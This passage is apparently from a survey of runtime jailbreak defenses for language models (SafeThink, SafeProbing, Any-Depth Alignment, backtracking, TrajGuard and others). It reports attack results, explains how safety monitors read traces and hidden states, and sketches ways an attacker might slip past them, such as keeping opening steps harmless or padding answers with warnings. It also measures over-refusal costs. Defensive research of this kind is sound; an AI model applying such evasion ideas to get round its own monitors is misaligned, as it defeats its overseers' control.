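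Ghosal and colleagues describe the chance of a safe step under attack as close to zero, but finding no safe step in 20 samples is also consistent with somewhat higher values. If the chance were about 3.4% per sample, for example, a set of 20 would contain no safe step half of the time. Best-of-N sampling would still be impractical at that level. SafeThink relies on safe continuations existing and on a few words being enough to make them likely again.

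### Results on six models

The main tests covered six open image-and-text models and four sets of attacks. JailbreakV-28K combines written jailbreaks with various images. Hades, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench put harmful content into the image itself. FigStep turns requests into pictures of text such as "Steps to", and MM-SafetyBench uses generated pictures, text or both. Each model answered every prompt three times, and the attack counted as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the trace or the answer of any of the three responses. This test is stricter than judging a single answer.

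On JailbreakV-28K, SafeThink reduced the attack success rate on LlamaV-o1 from 63.33% to 5.74%. On Hades, the rate on R1-Onevision fell from 69.07% to 5.65%, well below the 19.13% of its base model. The largest reduction on MM-SafetyBench was from 59.64% to 2.84%, on Vision-R1. These are some of the best results, but the others were also good. For example, R1-Onevision's rate on JailbreakV-28K fell from 50.62% to 10.36%.

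The choice of monitor made little difference. The rate on LlamaV-o1 fell to 4.82% with Qwen3Guard in place of Llama Guard 3. Neither monitor served as the judge, so the tests avoid the overlap that complicated SafeNudge's results.

Ghosal and colleagues also compared SafeThink with methods that shorten the reasoning or add a fixed reminder. LessThink starts the trace with a statement that the model can answer without thinking much. SafePath, in the version that needs no training, starts it with "Let's think about safety first". The table gives averages over several models, with accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images:

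| Safeguard | Attack success rate | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| ZeroThink | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| LessThink | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| SafePath | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

SafeThink barely affected accuracy, which fell from 65.20% to 65.00% in the example that Ghosal and colleagues highlight. This makes sense because the safeguard acts only when the monitor detects an unsafe step, and mathematics questions rarely lead to one.

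SafeThink added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to responses that took roughly 7 to 9 seconds without it. However, these times come from jailbreak prompts, where an early refusal can shorten the response and offset the time spent on monitoring. On an ordinary request, the monitor would check a full-length trace without that saving.

### Why the first steps matter most

In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues allowed SafeThink to intervene only in the first few steps. They tested LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K, R1-Onevision on Hades and OpenVLThinker on FigStep. In all three cases, intervening in the first one to three steps sharply reduced the attack success rate, and allowing later interventions made little further difference. They suggest that the early steps set the plan for the rest of the trace, so a trace that starts safely usually stays safe.

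Ri and colleagues found a similar pattern in text-only models. They cut reasoning traces short at various points and had the model write eight final answers from each shortened trace. They measured how split the answers were with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that are refusals. This is 1 when the answers are evenly split and 0 when they all agree. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace, and a 95% refusal rate would give 0.19. The rest of the trace therefore seldom changed whether the model refused.

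But harmful text can appear later than the decision to comply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *ReasoningGuard* that unsafe content appears mainly in the middle and late parts of a trace, after the model has restated the problem. A monitor that reads only the first three steps might miss it. The attacks in the depth experiment evidently produced unsafe text early enough for SafeThink to catch it. An attacker who knew about the limit could try to keep the opening steps harmless, which Ghosal and colleagues didn't test. Operators would be safer leaving the monitor on throughout, even if it rarely has to act after the third step.

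Ghosal and colleagues also argue that early intervention preserves usefulness, because the divergence over the whole trace is at most the sum of the divergences at the corrected steps. This bound is weak reassurance, because even one correction is a large change. Raising the chance of a safe step from 0.5% to 70%, as in the invented example, requires a divergence of at least 3.1. The bound also describes traces under attack, whereas ordinary users are protected because the monitor seldom fires on their requests.

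### Where SafeThink could fail

Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 random samples from the same four attack sets used in the main tests. They describe the samples as held out, and picking one phrase from a short list leaves little room for overfitting. Still, the results only show how well the phrase works on attacks like those used to select it. Testing it on a fifth set would have given better evidence that it works on unfamiliar attacks.

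The method also needs a trace that the monitor can read. A company running a reasoning model can read its traces, but Latif and colleagues note that proprietary services usually hide them from users, so a customer couldn't add SafeThink to such a service. Even a readable trace may be a poor guide to what the model will do. Ri and colleagues looked for places where a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of these switches had no measurable effect on the final answer.

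A safe trace can also lead to a harmful answer, which SafeThink would miss because it stops monitoring when the trace ends. Wang and colleagues judged traces and answers separately. On the reasoning model R1-Llama-8B, an attack called Mousetrap, which disguises the request with a kind of cipher, produced harmful traces in 14% of cases but harmful answers in 74%. They also tested a version of the model trained to begin its reasoning with a safety reminder. On AdvBench, none of its traces received the worst harm rating, but 40% of its answers did.

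This can't have happened often on the four attack sets Ghosal and colleagues tested, because their low attack success rates count harmful answers as well as harmful traces. It could happen more often with disguised requests. A second check on the answer would be an obvious precaution.

### Other reminders inserted into reasoning

Several other methods from 2025 and 2026 insert text into the trace, and they differ mainly in what triggers the insertion. The closest to SafeThink is *SFCoT* (2026), which scores each reasoning step for its wording, meaning and compliance with policy, and corrects unsafe steps as they appear. Thinking Intervention, described in *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), places guidance directly in the trace. Outside jailbreak defense, *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) used rule-based edits to reasoning to raise compliance with a medical protocol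 from 25.1% to 83.5% of cases.

ReasoningGuard, the system that Wang and colleagues built, uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A token that receives unusually high attention from the tokens after it often marks the point where the model moves from restating the request to working on it. ReasoningGuard inserts its reminder there, which includes the question "should I even be answering this?" It then samples 10 continuations and keeps the one that pays the most attention to the reminder. On R1-Qwen-7B, a text-only reasoning model, the averages over two sets of harmful requests and four jailbreak attacks were:

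| Safeguard | Harmful traces | Harmful answers | Average accuracy on three ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 46.4% | 71.6% |
| SafePath | 9.9% | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Thinking Intervention | 0.8% | 10.1% | 66.5% |
| ReasoningGuard | 0.3% | 4.6% | 67.5% |

ReasoningGuard added only 5% to the time per token, but accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 92.9% to 84.5%. Unlike SafeThink, it inserts the reminder without first finding anything unsafe, so it does this for harmless questions too.

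SafeRemind, from *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026), inserts a reminder when the model is very sure of its next token. At the end of each line, it measures the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is low when one token dominates, and adds the reminder if the entropy is below 0.5. By default, it does this at most once per trace. Fei and colleagues' *Nudging* uses the opposite trigger and steps in when the model is unsure. Kim and colleagues reason that a confident model has committed to a course and is unlikely to reconsider without help. But a model can be just as confident about a harmless course, so low entropy doesn't indicate harm.

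On DeepSeek-R1 7B, SafeRemind raised the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 53% to 90%. Mathematics accuracy fell from 88.4% to 86.2%, and refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 4.4% to 19.2%. Inserting the reminder into every trace made all the answers to harmful requests safe, but mathematics accuracy fell to 79.6% and the model refused 31.6% of the harmless questions. Using the trigger instead avoided about three quarters of the loss in mathematics accuracy and a little less than half of the extra refusals.

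SafeRemind also did well against four jailbreak attacks, but some of them were weak tests. The unprotected model gave safe answers 62% of the time under DeepInception and 68% under PAIR, compared with 53% when given the same requests directly.

Ri and colleagues tested three of these reminders independently, using 2,500 harmful requests from difficult test sets and 2,885 harmless ones. PSR, the one not yet mentioned, adds regular pauses in which the model reviews what it has written. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmful requests that the model answered and the second is the share of harmless requests that it refused:

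| Model | No safeguard | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 30.7% / 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 31.9% / 71.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% / 44.9% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 22.5% / 48.8% |

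None of the reminders improved both figures on any model. On Phi-4-Reasoning, they prevented about 15 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests but caused more than 30 extra refusals per 100 harmless requests. The reminders also made the traces less likely to switch between refusing and complying. Ri and colleagues conclude that such phrases mostly push the model towards refusal instead of getting it to weigh the request.

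They didn't include SafeThink, which may avoid much of this drawback because it adds the phrase to a harmless request only if its monitor scores a reasoning step as unsafe. But the monitor is most likely to make that mistake on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest. Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary use with MathVista, whose mathematics questions are unlikely to trigger the monitor.

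## SafeProbing, Any-Depth Alignment and backtracking: using the model's own recognition of harm

Jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after giving harmful instructions. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B filled in ReNeLLM's table about hacking databases, it listed the steps of an attack and used the last row for a disclaimer about legality and ethics. Zhao and colleagues take such warnings as a sign that the model still recognises the harm but continues because it favours fluent continuation. A simpler explanation is that warnings often follow dangerous instructions in training data. Either way, if a warning is more probable after harmful text than after harmless text, software can use the difference to detect harm.

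SafeProbing directly measures the probability of a warning. Any-Depth Alignment makes the model restart its turn partway through an answer to see whether it now refuses. Backtracking trains the model to abandon a harmful answer on its own.

### SafeProbing: measuring how likely a warning is

The base model writes its answer as usual, and the software picks 20% of the steps at random as checkpoints. At each one, it copies the answer so far and adds "Note that this is". A tuned copy of the model then computes how probable it is that the next words are "illegal and unethical". The result is a loss, L, which is low when the phrase is likely:

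```
L = −(1/n) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token n)]
```

The n tokens are those of the phrase "illegal and unethical". Each probability depends on the prompt, the answer so far, the words "Note that this is" and the earlier tokens of the phrase. If L is below the threshold of 2.0, the software stops the answer and returns a standard refusal. Otherwise, the base model continues the answer without the added words in its context.

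In this invented example, each word is one token:

| Answer so far | P("illegal") | P("and") | P("unethical") | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to break into a house | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| How to bake bread | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.53 |

The software would stop the first answer and let the second continue. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token.

The loss can rise again once the harmful part is over. For the hacking table, it was 8.63 after the opening sentence, 1.85 after the first step and 0.37 after the third, but 5.91 after the disclaimer, so a check at the end would have missed the harm. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that collects successful strategies, the defence success rate on Qwen was 26.7% without a safeguard, 28.8% with a probe of only the finished answer, and 96.0% with checkpoints throughout the answer. The difference between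 the last two was smaller on Mistral-7B, at 86.9% and 99.0%.

This is a weakness of the probe, which responds mainly to the latest text, not of checks at the end of a response in general. Self-evaluation, which prompts the model to classify its own response as harmful or not, reached 87.7% against the same attack on Qwen.

Zhao and colleagues tuned the copy on 600 answers labelled harmful or harmless, 200 ordinary answers and 100 refusals. Another 100 ordinary examples helped preserve its general behaviour. The training converts the loss, L, into a score, 2/(1 + exp(βL)), which is 1 when the warning is certain and approaches 0 as the warning becomes unlikely. The constant β sets how sharply the score falls as L rises. The training then pushes the score towards 1 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones.

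### How well SafeProbing works

Zhao and colleagues tested SafeProbing on the same AdvBench requests and seven jailbreak attacks as SafeDecoding, which had brought little improvement. Backtranslation, one of the safeguards in the comparison, has the model guess what request could have led to its answer. The table gives average defence success rates, with the extra time measured on ordinary requests to Qwen:

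| Safeguard | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 12.3% | None |
| Backtranslation | 85.5% | 75.1% | 119% |
| Self-evaluation | 80.1% | 93.6% | 30% |
| SafeProbing | 95.1% | 98.2% | 48% |

Much of SafeProbing's lead over self-evaluation on Qwen comes from DRA, an attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. Self-evaluation stopped 41.3% of these attempts and SafeProbing stopped 95.6%. Without DRA, self-evaluation would average 86.6% and SafeProbing 95.1%.

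SafeProbing helped less with undisguised requests from HEx-PHI, where it raised Qwen's defence success rate from 86.2% to 91.0%. An answer can be harmful without being clearly illegal, so a probe built on one phrase may miss some kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues chose the phrase because it had the lowest loss of four candidates on harmful answers. They didn't report losses on harmless answers, which also matter because a phrase that is likely in both cases is a poor detector of harm.

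They did test how the threshold and the tuning affect false alarms. The table gives the average defence success rate over three attacks and the number of XSTest's 250 safe questions that each version refused:

| Version | Threshold | Qwen: defence success | Qwen: safe questions refused | Mistral: defence success | Mistral: safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.0 | 75.1% | 10 | 69.5% | 2 |
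| Untuned | 2.0 | 90.3% | 23 | 87.4% | 17 |
| Untuned | 2.5 | 93.1% | 38 | 93.1% | 51 |
| Tuned | 2.0 | 93.1% | 18 | 97.8% | 11 |

On Qwen, tuning protected as well as the highest threshold, with fewer than half as many refusals. Backtranslation refused 37 of the safe questions on Qwen and 57 on Mistral. Because the untuned base model still writes the answers, SafeProbing can harm ordinary use only through false alarms and delay. Mathematics scores didn't change on either model.

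At its main setting, SafeProbing takes longer than self-evaluation, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as adding less overhead than existing detection methods. Checking only 5% of the steps reduces the extra time to 12% but lowers defence success against ReNeLLM on Qwen from 87.9% to 81.5%, probably because harmful passages can fall between checks. If each step has a 20% chance of being checked, a 20-token passage goes entirely unchecked about 1% of the time (0.8^20), compared with 36% if the chance is 5%.

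Results on other models were less consistent. With another set of harmful requests, tuned SafeProbing stopped at least 92% of AutoDAN-Turbo, ReNeLLM and REDA attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, but only 75%, 69% and 61% of DRA attempts, respectively.

None of these attacks targeted the probe. Since the loss rises after a disclaimer, an attacker could ask the model to put a warning after every step, which would be an easy adaptive attack to test. Some random checkpoints would still fall between a step and its warning, but the earlier warnings might keep the loss high.

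### Any-Depth Alignment: starting the assistant's turn again

In a chat model's input, a marker token opens each assistant turn, and safety training mostly teaches the model to refuse immediately after it. Any-Depth Alignment inserts this marker again partway through an answer. The model then predicts its next words from the position where it usually refuses, but with the harmful text now in its context. The method relies on the shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues described, instead of trying to correct it.

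Zhang and colleagues built two versions. The rethinking version needs no training. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary branch of the answer, inserts the marker and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the user gets the refusal and the answer ends. Otherwise, the software deletes the branch and the original answer continues.

The probe version feeds the marker through the model once, without generating any text, and a small classifier uses the hidden state at the marker to determine whether to stop. This classifier was over 99.5% accurate on held-out examples.

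There is also some direct evidence that the marker reactivates refusal. Zhang and colleagues tracked several internal features associated with refusal in Gemma-2. These features were almost inactive while the model continued a harmful answer, then became strongly active at the reinserted marker. However, this was a single example, and the tool for identifying the features came from the base model, not the chat version they were studying.

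### Tests with long harmful openings

Zhang and colleagues used forced openings of up to 2,500 tokens, far longer than the few words in most tests. This table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B with 500 harmful tokens already in place:

| Safeguard | AdvBench requests refused | Safe XSTest questions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Deeper training | 58.1% | 12.8% |
| Self-evaluation | 99.2% | 20.6% |
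| Granite Guardian, a separate detector | 99.6% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 90.8% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 100.0% | 0.4% |

For the methods that add checks, the last column shows only how often a check fired. The 0.4% is therefore in addition to the model's own refusals and doesn't mean that the probe reduced them from 14.0%.

The probe stayed near 100% on all nine open models tested, at every length. But the harmful openings and the harmful examples used to train the probe both came from a GPT model that the researchers had trained to misbehave, while the harmless examples came from other sources. The probe may partly have learned to recognise the GPT model's style, which would make this test too easy.

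The rethinking version avoids this problem because it has no classifier. It also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, whose hidden states outsiders can't read. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker indirectly by adding an assistant turn to the conversation. Claude then refused at least 90% of the time on all four test sets, with openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Without the added turn, its refusal rate fell to 15% or less as the openings got longer.

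### Tests with jailbreak prompts

Jailbreak prompts are a better test of the probe, since the model under attack writes the harmful text itself. The table gives average attack success rates on 50 AdvBench requests over four attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores a branching set of prompts. Each safeguard checked the answer every 25 tokens:

| Model | None | Self-evaluation | Rethinking | Probe | Granite Guardian |
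|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The probe's low rates suggest that it learned something beyond one model's style. Attack success fell below 3% only with the probe, and only on four of the five models, although the paper's summary gives that figure for Any-Depth Alignment without these limits. On a second set of requests, JailbreakBench, attack success with the probe averaged between 3.5% and 8.0%.

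Granite Guardian did at least as well as the probe on four of the models, so the probe's main advantages are its speed and fewer false alarms. A separate detector must process the whole answer at each check, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer. The probe reuses the calculations the model has already made, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length.

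These success rates also rely on an unusual definition, which counts an attack as successful if no check led to a refusal, whether or not the answer was harmful. The rates can therefore overstate the danger by including harmless answers. They can also understate it, because if a check stops an answer late, the attack counts as failed even if the user has already read useful instructions.

The definition may help explain why results for self-evaluation differ so much. On the same Qwen model, PAIR succeeded against self-evaluation 72% of the time in these tests but 14% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which counted an attack as successful only if Llama Guard 3 judged the answer harmful. The two groups also used different PAIR prompts.

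### Backtracking: training the model to start again

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. If the model writes this token, the software gives the user only the text that follows it. The earlier part of the answer stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer second answer.

The training starts from a prompt with one safe and one unsafe answer. The researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2 labelled the part that was left as unsafe. They then trained the model to follow that part with a reset and the safe answer. They left the unsafe part out of the training target so that the model didn't learn to write it.

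After this stage, the models almost never reset. A second stage, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely:

```
Preferred                                        Rejected
unsafe beginning + reset + safe answer           unsafe answer
safe answer                                      safe beginning + reset + unsafe answer
```

The second stage made Llama-3-8B reset on 49.9% of harmful requests, up from 0.2%, and Gemma-2-2B on 60.6%, up from 2.4%. Many of these resets were unnecessary, since models trained on the same data without backtracking gave unsafe answers to only about 5% and 11% of the requests. In one example, Llama declined to write a fake news tutorial, reset and declined again. The second type of pair may be partly responsible. Its rejected answer contains both a needless reset and an unsafe ending, so the model can learn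 to avoid the ending without learning to avoid the reset.

On 1,033 harmful requests, backtracking reduced the share of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma. The effect was larger when users could try repeatedly. With random sampling and ten attempts per request, the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer fell from 66% to 16% for Llama. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, and MT-Bench scores rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma.

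The researchers also designed an adaptive attack, which few of the studies in this area have done. They changed GCG's search so that it looks for a string that makes a harmful opening likely and also keeps the probability of a reset below about 0.7% at every token of that opening. If the model still reset later on, they extended the target to cover everything it had written before the reset and searched again. Each request got up to an hour on a powerful graphics processor. The attack success rates were:

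| Attack | Gemma, standard training | Gemma, backtracking | Llama, standard training | Llama, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| Adaptive attack | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

The adaptive attack was weaker than AutoDAN, which doesn't take resets into account, so a determined attacker could probably devise a stronger one. The tests also assumed that attackers couldn't type the reset token or change its probability, but someone running the model on their own hardware could block the token.

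The AutoDAN result on Llama contradicts the researchers' observation that answers after a reset are almost always safe. Llama reset in 84.5% of attempts, but 37.0% of attempts succeeded, so in at least 21.5% the model must have reset and then answered harmfully. The researchers mention the option of returning a standard refusal after every reset. This would have reduced the success rate to at most 15.5%, the share of attempts without a reset, but it would also turn every unnecessary reset into a refusal.

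### Rewinding before and after backtracking

A year earlier, *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a way for a model to revise its text without any training. The model drafts several short continuations and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the text is harmful. The software asks the question twice, swapping the options the second time, in case the model is biased towards one letter. It then goes back and explores other branches, favouring those with good scores and those it has seldom tried. After enough rounds, it adds the most-visited continuation to the answer and repeats the search.

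RAIN lowered GCG's success rate from 94% to 19% on Vicuna-33B, but only from 86% to 72% on Vicuna-7B, possibly because small models are too poor at judging their own text. In a separate test, LLaMA-7B labelled answers correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 81% for LLaMA-30B. RAIN's search also made the larger models take about four times as long to answer, a far greater delay than the other methods in this section add.

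Later work on backtracking tried to preserve good text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that a full reset is wasteful when a model has written pages of acceptable text and one toxic phrase. Its method, BSAFE, goes back to any point and replaces only the offending part. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, criticise BSAFE for repeating the harmful passage before editing it, which uses extra tokens. Their model instead writes one token for the type of problem and another for the number of tokens to delete.

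To create training examples, Sel and colleagues insert harmful passages into good answers, so they know exactly where the deletion should start and what should follow it. They then use reinforcement learning, with another language model as critic:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1.0 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1.0 |
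| Deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves harmful text in the answer | −1.0 |

Needless deletions, which backtracking never directly penalised, now reduce the model's reward. But the model earns the same reward for writing something harmful and deleting it as for never writing it, which could be a problem if users see the text before it disappears. Sel and colleagues add a penalty only for harmful passages the model repeats from the training data.

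In tests with attacks that place harmful text in the middle of an answer, the method reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 81% to 3%. Training on the constructed examples alone accounted for nearly all of that reduction, bringing the rate down to 5%. Across the five models tested, reinforcement learning changed the rate by no more than two percentage points in either direction.

### What each method needs, and what users see

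| Method | Extra training | Access needed | When it detects harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeProbing | A tuned copy, which is optional | Token probabilities | Ends the answer with a refusal |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | None | Ability to add an assistant turn | Ends the answer with a refusal |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | A small classifier for each model | Hidden states | Ends the answer |
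| Backtracking | Retraining the model itself | Model parameters | Discards the text and starts again |
| RAIN | None | Control of decoding | Tries another branch before adding any text |

These safeguards may act only after harmful text has reached the user's screen. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that Any-Depth Alignment can let a few harmful tokens through. SafeProbing has the same limitation, because its loss falls only after something harmful appears. In one example, the loss was still 4.37 after an introduction to identity theft and dropped to 0.16 only once the answer had described how to gather victims' personal details.

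A service could delete the text from the screen, but this does little against an attacker who records the words as they arrive. A short delay is more reliable. If the software checks every 25 tokens and shows each batch only after it passes, the user never sees the batch that the detector flags. Earlier batches may still contain harm that the detector missed at first.

Backtracking is harder to combine with a short delay because a reset can come at any point and cancels everything before it. The service has to wait for the whole answer to be sure of showing nothing that the model later discards. On harmful requests, where resets are common, the first useful word arrived about a second later on average. Sel and colleagues suggest holding back a small buffer of text, but this hides a deletion completely only if the buffer is at least as long as the deleted passage.

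### Models with little safety training

Detecting harm seems to depend less on safety training than refusing does. In the RAIN tests, the base version of Llama-2-70B, which had no safety training, judged the harmfulness of answers correctly 98% of the time. On Ministral-8B, attacks still succeeded 60.0% of the time against the rethinking version of Any-Depth Alignment, because the model often failed to refuse even after the marker. The probe reduced the rate to 2.0%, so harmful and harmless answers evidently produced different hidden states even when the model didn't refuse.

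For such models, letting the software issue the refusal is safer than relying on the model to do so. SafeProbing takes this approach, and it worked well on Mistral, which Zhao and colleagues describe as weakly safety-trained. Tuning raised the average defence success rate by 10 points on Mistral, compared with 3 on Qwen. Backtracking doesn't need earlier safety training either, since the researchers started from base models and taught them both the reset and the safe answer. However, the operator must be able and willing to retrain the model.

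Further training can weaken the signal that a detector relies on. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on ordinary instructions without updating their probe. After 1,000 training steps, the probe still caught over 99% of forced openings of 100 tokens, but AutoDAN's success rate against it rose from 2% to 44%. An operator who adapts a model to a new task would therefore need to retest the detector with both jailbreak prompts and forced openings.

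## TrajGuard and TERM: watching and changing the model's internal states

The probe in Any-Depth Alignment reads a single hidden state, at a marker that the software inserts from time to time. TrajGuard reads the hidden states at every token, without inserting a marker, and stops the answer if they keep moving towards a region associated with harmful requests. TERM also monitors the model's internal calculations, but it alters them and lets the model continue writing.

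### Disguised prompts and revealing answers

To build TrajGuard, Liu and colleagues first mapped two regions of hidden states for each model, one from 8,000 harmless instructions and one from 10,000 harmful ones. They used the instructions without answers because safety-trained models refuse many harmful requests, so harmful answers are often unavailable.

Liu and colleagues then followed the hidden states during successful jailbreaks. At the end of the prompt, these states often overlapped with the harmless region, but they moved towards the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. They explain that a prompt can hide its purpose behind a story or a code, but a useful answer has to spell out what to do.

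The speed of this drift varied between models. On average, Llama-2-7B wrote more than 37 tokens before its score crossed the danger line, while Vicuna-7B's score crossed it almost immediately. A detector that checked only the first 20 tokens would therefore miss many harmful answers from Llama-2. These are averages, so some answers may drift much later or not at all.

The finding seems to conflict with Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' plots of Llama-3.1-8B, in which harmful and harmless conversations separated at the inserted marker but not at the last word written. One possible reason is that TrajGuard combines hidden states from several tokens and layers, which could reveal a signal too weak to see in just one.

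### From distances to an alarm

TrajGuard measures how far a hidden state is from the centre of each region, relative to how widely that region spreads (the Mahalanobis distance). A state three units from the centre is far away if most of the region lies within one unit in that direction, but close if most of it lies within five. The basic score is:

```
r = distance from the harmless cluster − distance from the harmful cluster
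```

A positive r means that the state is closer to the harmful cluster. The software turns r into an alarm as follows:

1. In each of eight layers, it averages the hidden states of the last three tokens, compresses the result to 64 numbers and calculates r.
2. It smooths each layer's r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and averages the eight layers.
3. It updates a running average, p, which starts at 0. The new p is 0.8 times the old p plus 0.2 times the smoothed score.
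4. If p reaches the threshold at three tokens in a row, the software pauses the answer and has a language model classify the text so far as safe or unsafe.
5. If the verdict is unsafe, the answer ends. If it is safe, p goes back to 0 and the answer continues.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.5% of the scores from a set of harmless examples fell below it. In this invented example, the threshold is 2:

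| Token | Smoothed score | Running average (p) | High scores in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.13 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.70 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.16 | 3 (alarm) |

At token 5, for example, p is 0.8 × 1.41 + 0.2 × 5, or 2.13. If the language model classifies the text as safe but the smoothed score stays at 5, p rises from 0 to 1.00, 1.80, 2.44, 2.95 and then 3.36, so the next alarm comes five tokens later. A single score of 9 among zeros would raise p only to 1.8, which would not trigger an alarm.

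By default, the language model writing the answer also makes the final check, with instructions to ignore any commands in the text it is judging. Liu and colleagues call TrajGuard training-free because it doesn't change any model's parameters, but it needs thousands of labelled instructions and a new map for each model. They add that specialised fields such as medicine and law may need their own reference data.

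TrajGuard chooses its eight layers by measuring how far it has to push a jailbreak's hidden state in a random direction before the state leaves the harmful region, then taking the layers where this distance is shortest. This choice is surprising because jailbreaks in those layers are close to the edge of the harmful region, and a detector might be expected to work best where they are well inside it.

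### How well TrajGuard worked

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard on four models with 12 attacks, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer its top harm score of 5. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the 12 attacks, with the harm classifiers Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard for comparison:

| Model | No safeguard | Llama Guard 3, prompt only | Qwen3Guard, prompt only | TrajGuard |
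|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

TrajGuard's average defence success rate was therefore about 95%, compared with 35% without a safeguard. On a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the average attack success rate was 5%. The paper's text gives this as 0.05%, but its tables express rates as fractions, so 0.05 means 5%.

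TrajGuard did worst against requests written in a cipher, where it reduced the average attack success rate only from 29% to 14%, and against DeepInception's nested stories, which still succeeded 14% of the time. When Liu and colleagues replaced the default judge with a version of Qwen3Guard that they had trained on other examples of these two attacks, the rates fell to about 7% for ciphers and 3% for nested stories. Since only the judge had changed, the default judge must have let through many attacks that the monitor had flagged. Training a judge this way requires examples of the attack, which an operator facing a new kind of disguise wouldn't have.

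TrajGuard stopped the answer after 18 to 33 tokens against most attacks. Against DeepInception it took about 86 on average, enough for the user to have read some useful instructions. In one example, the prompt disguised a request for manipulation techniques as a science-fiction survival guide and told the model to begin with a specific sentence. TrajGuard stopped the answer while the model was still repeating that sentence.

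### False alarms and delay

TrajGuard's headline false positive rate of under 1.5% comes from one model, Vicuna, and includes only the refusals that TrajGuard added to the model's own. It added none on 200 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. On XSTest's 250 safe questions, it raised the refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points, from 37% to about 38.5%.

Without the final check by a language model, false positives on the harmless test prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points instead of 1.0. Evidently, many harmless answers about sensitive subjects also move towards the harmful region. The judge makes mistakes too, so how often the monitor calls it matters. When a single high score was enough for an alarm, XSTest refusals rose by 8.9 points instead of 1.5, although attack success fell from 5% to 2%. Requiring five high scores in a row lowered the extra refusals to 0.8 points but let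 10% of attacks succeed.

TrajGuard added an average of 5.2 milliseconds per token, but the delay was uneven. In another test, the monitor alone added 0.8 milliseconds per answer, while the monitor and judge together added 190 milliseconds. Most ordinary users would notice no delay, since the judge ran on only about 6 in every 100 Alpaca instructions. On XSTest, it ran about 47 times per 100 questions, pausing the answer each time.

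### What a fair comparison would need

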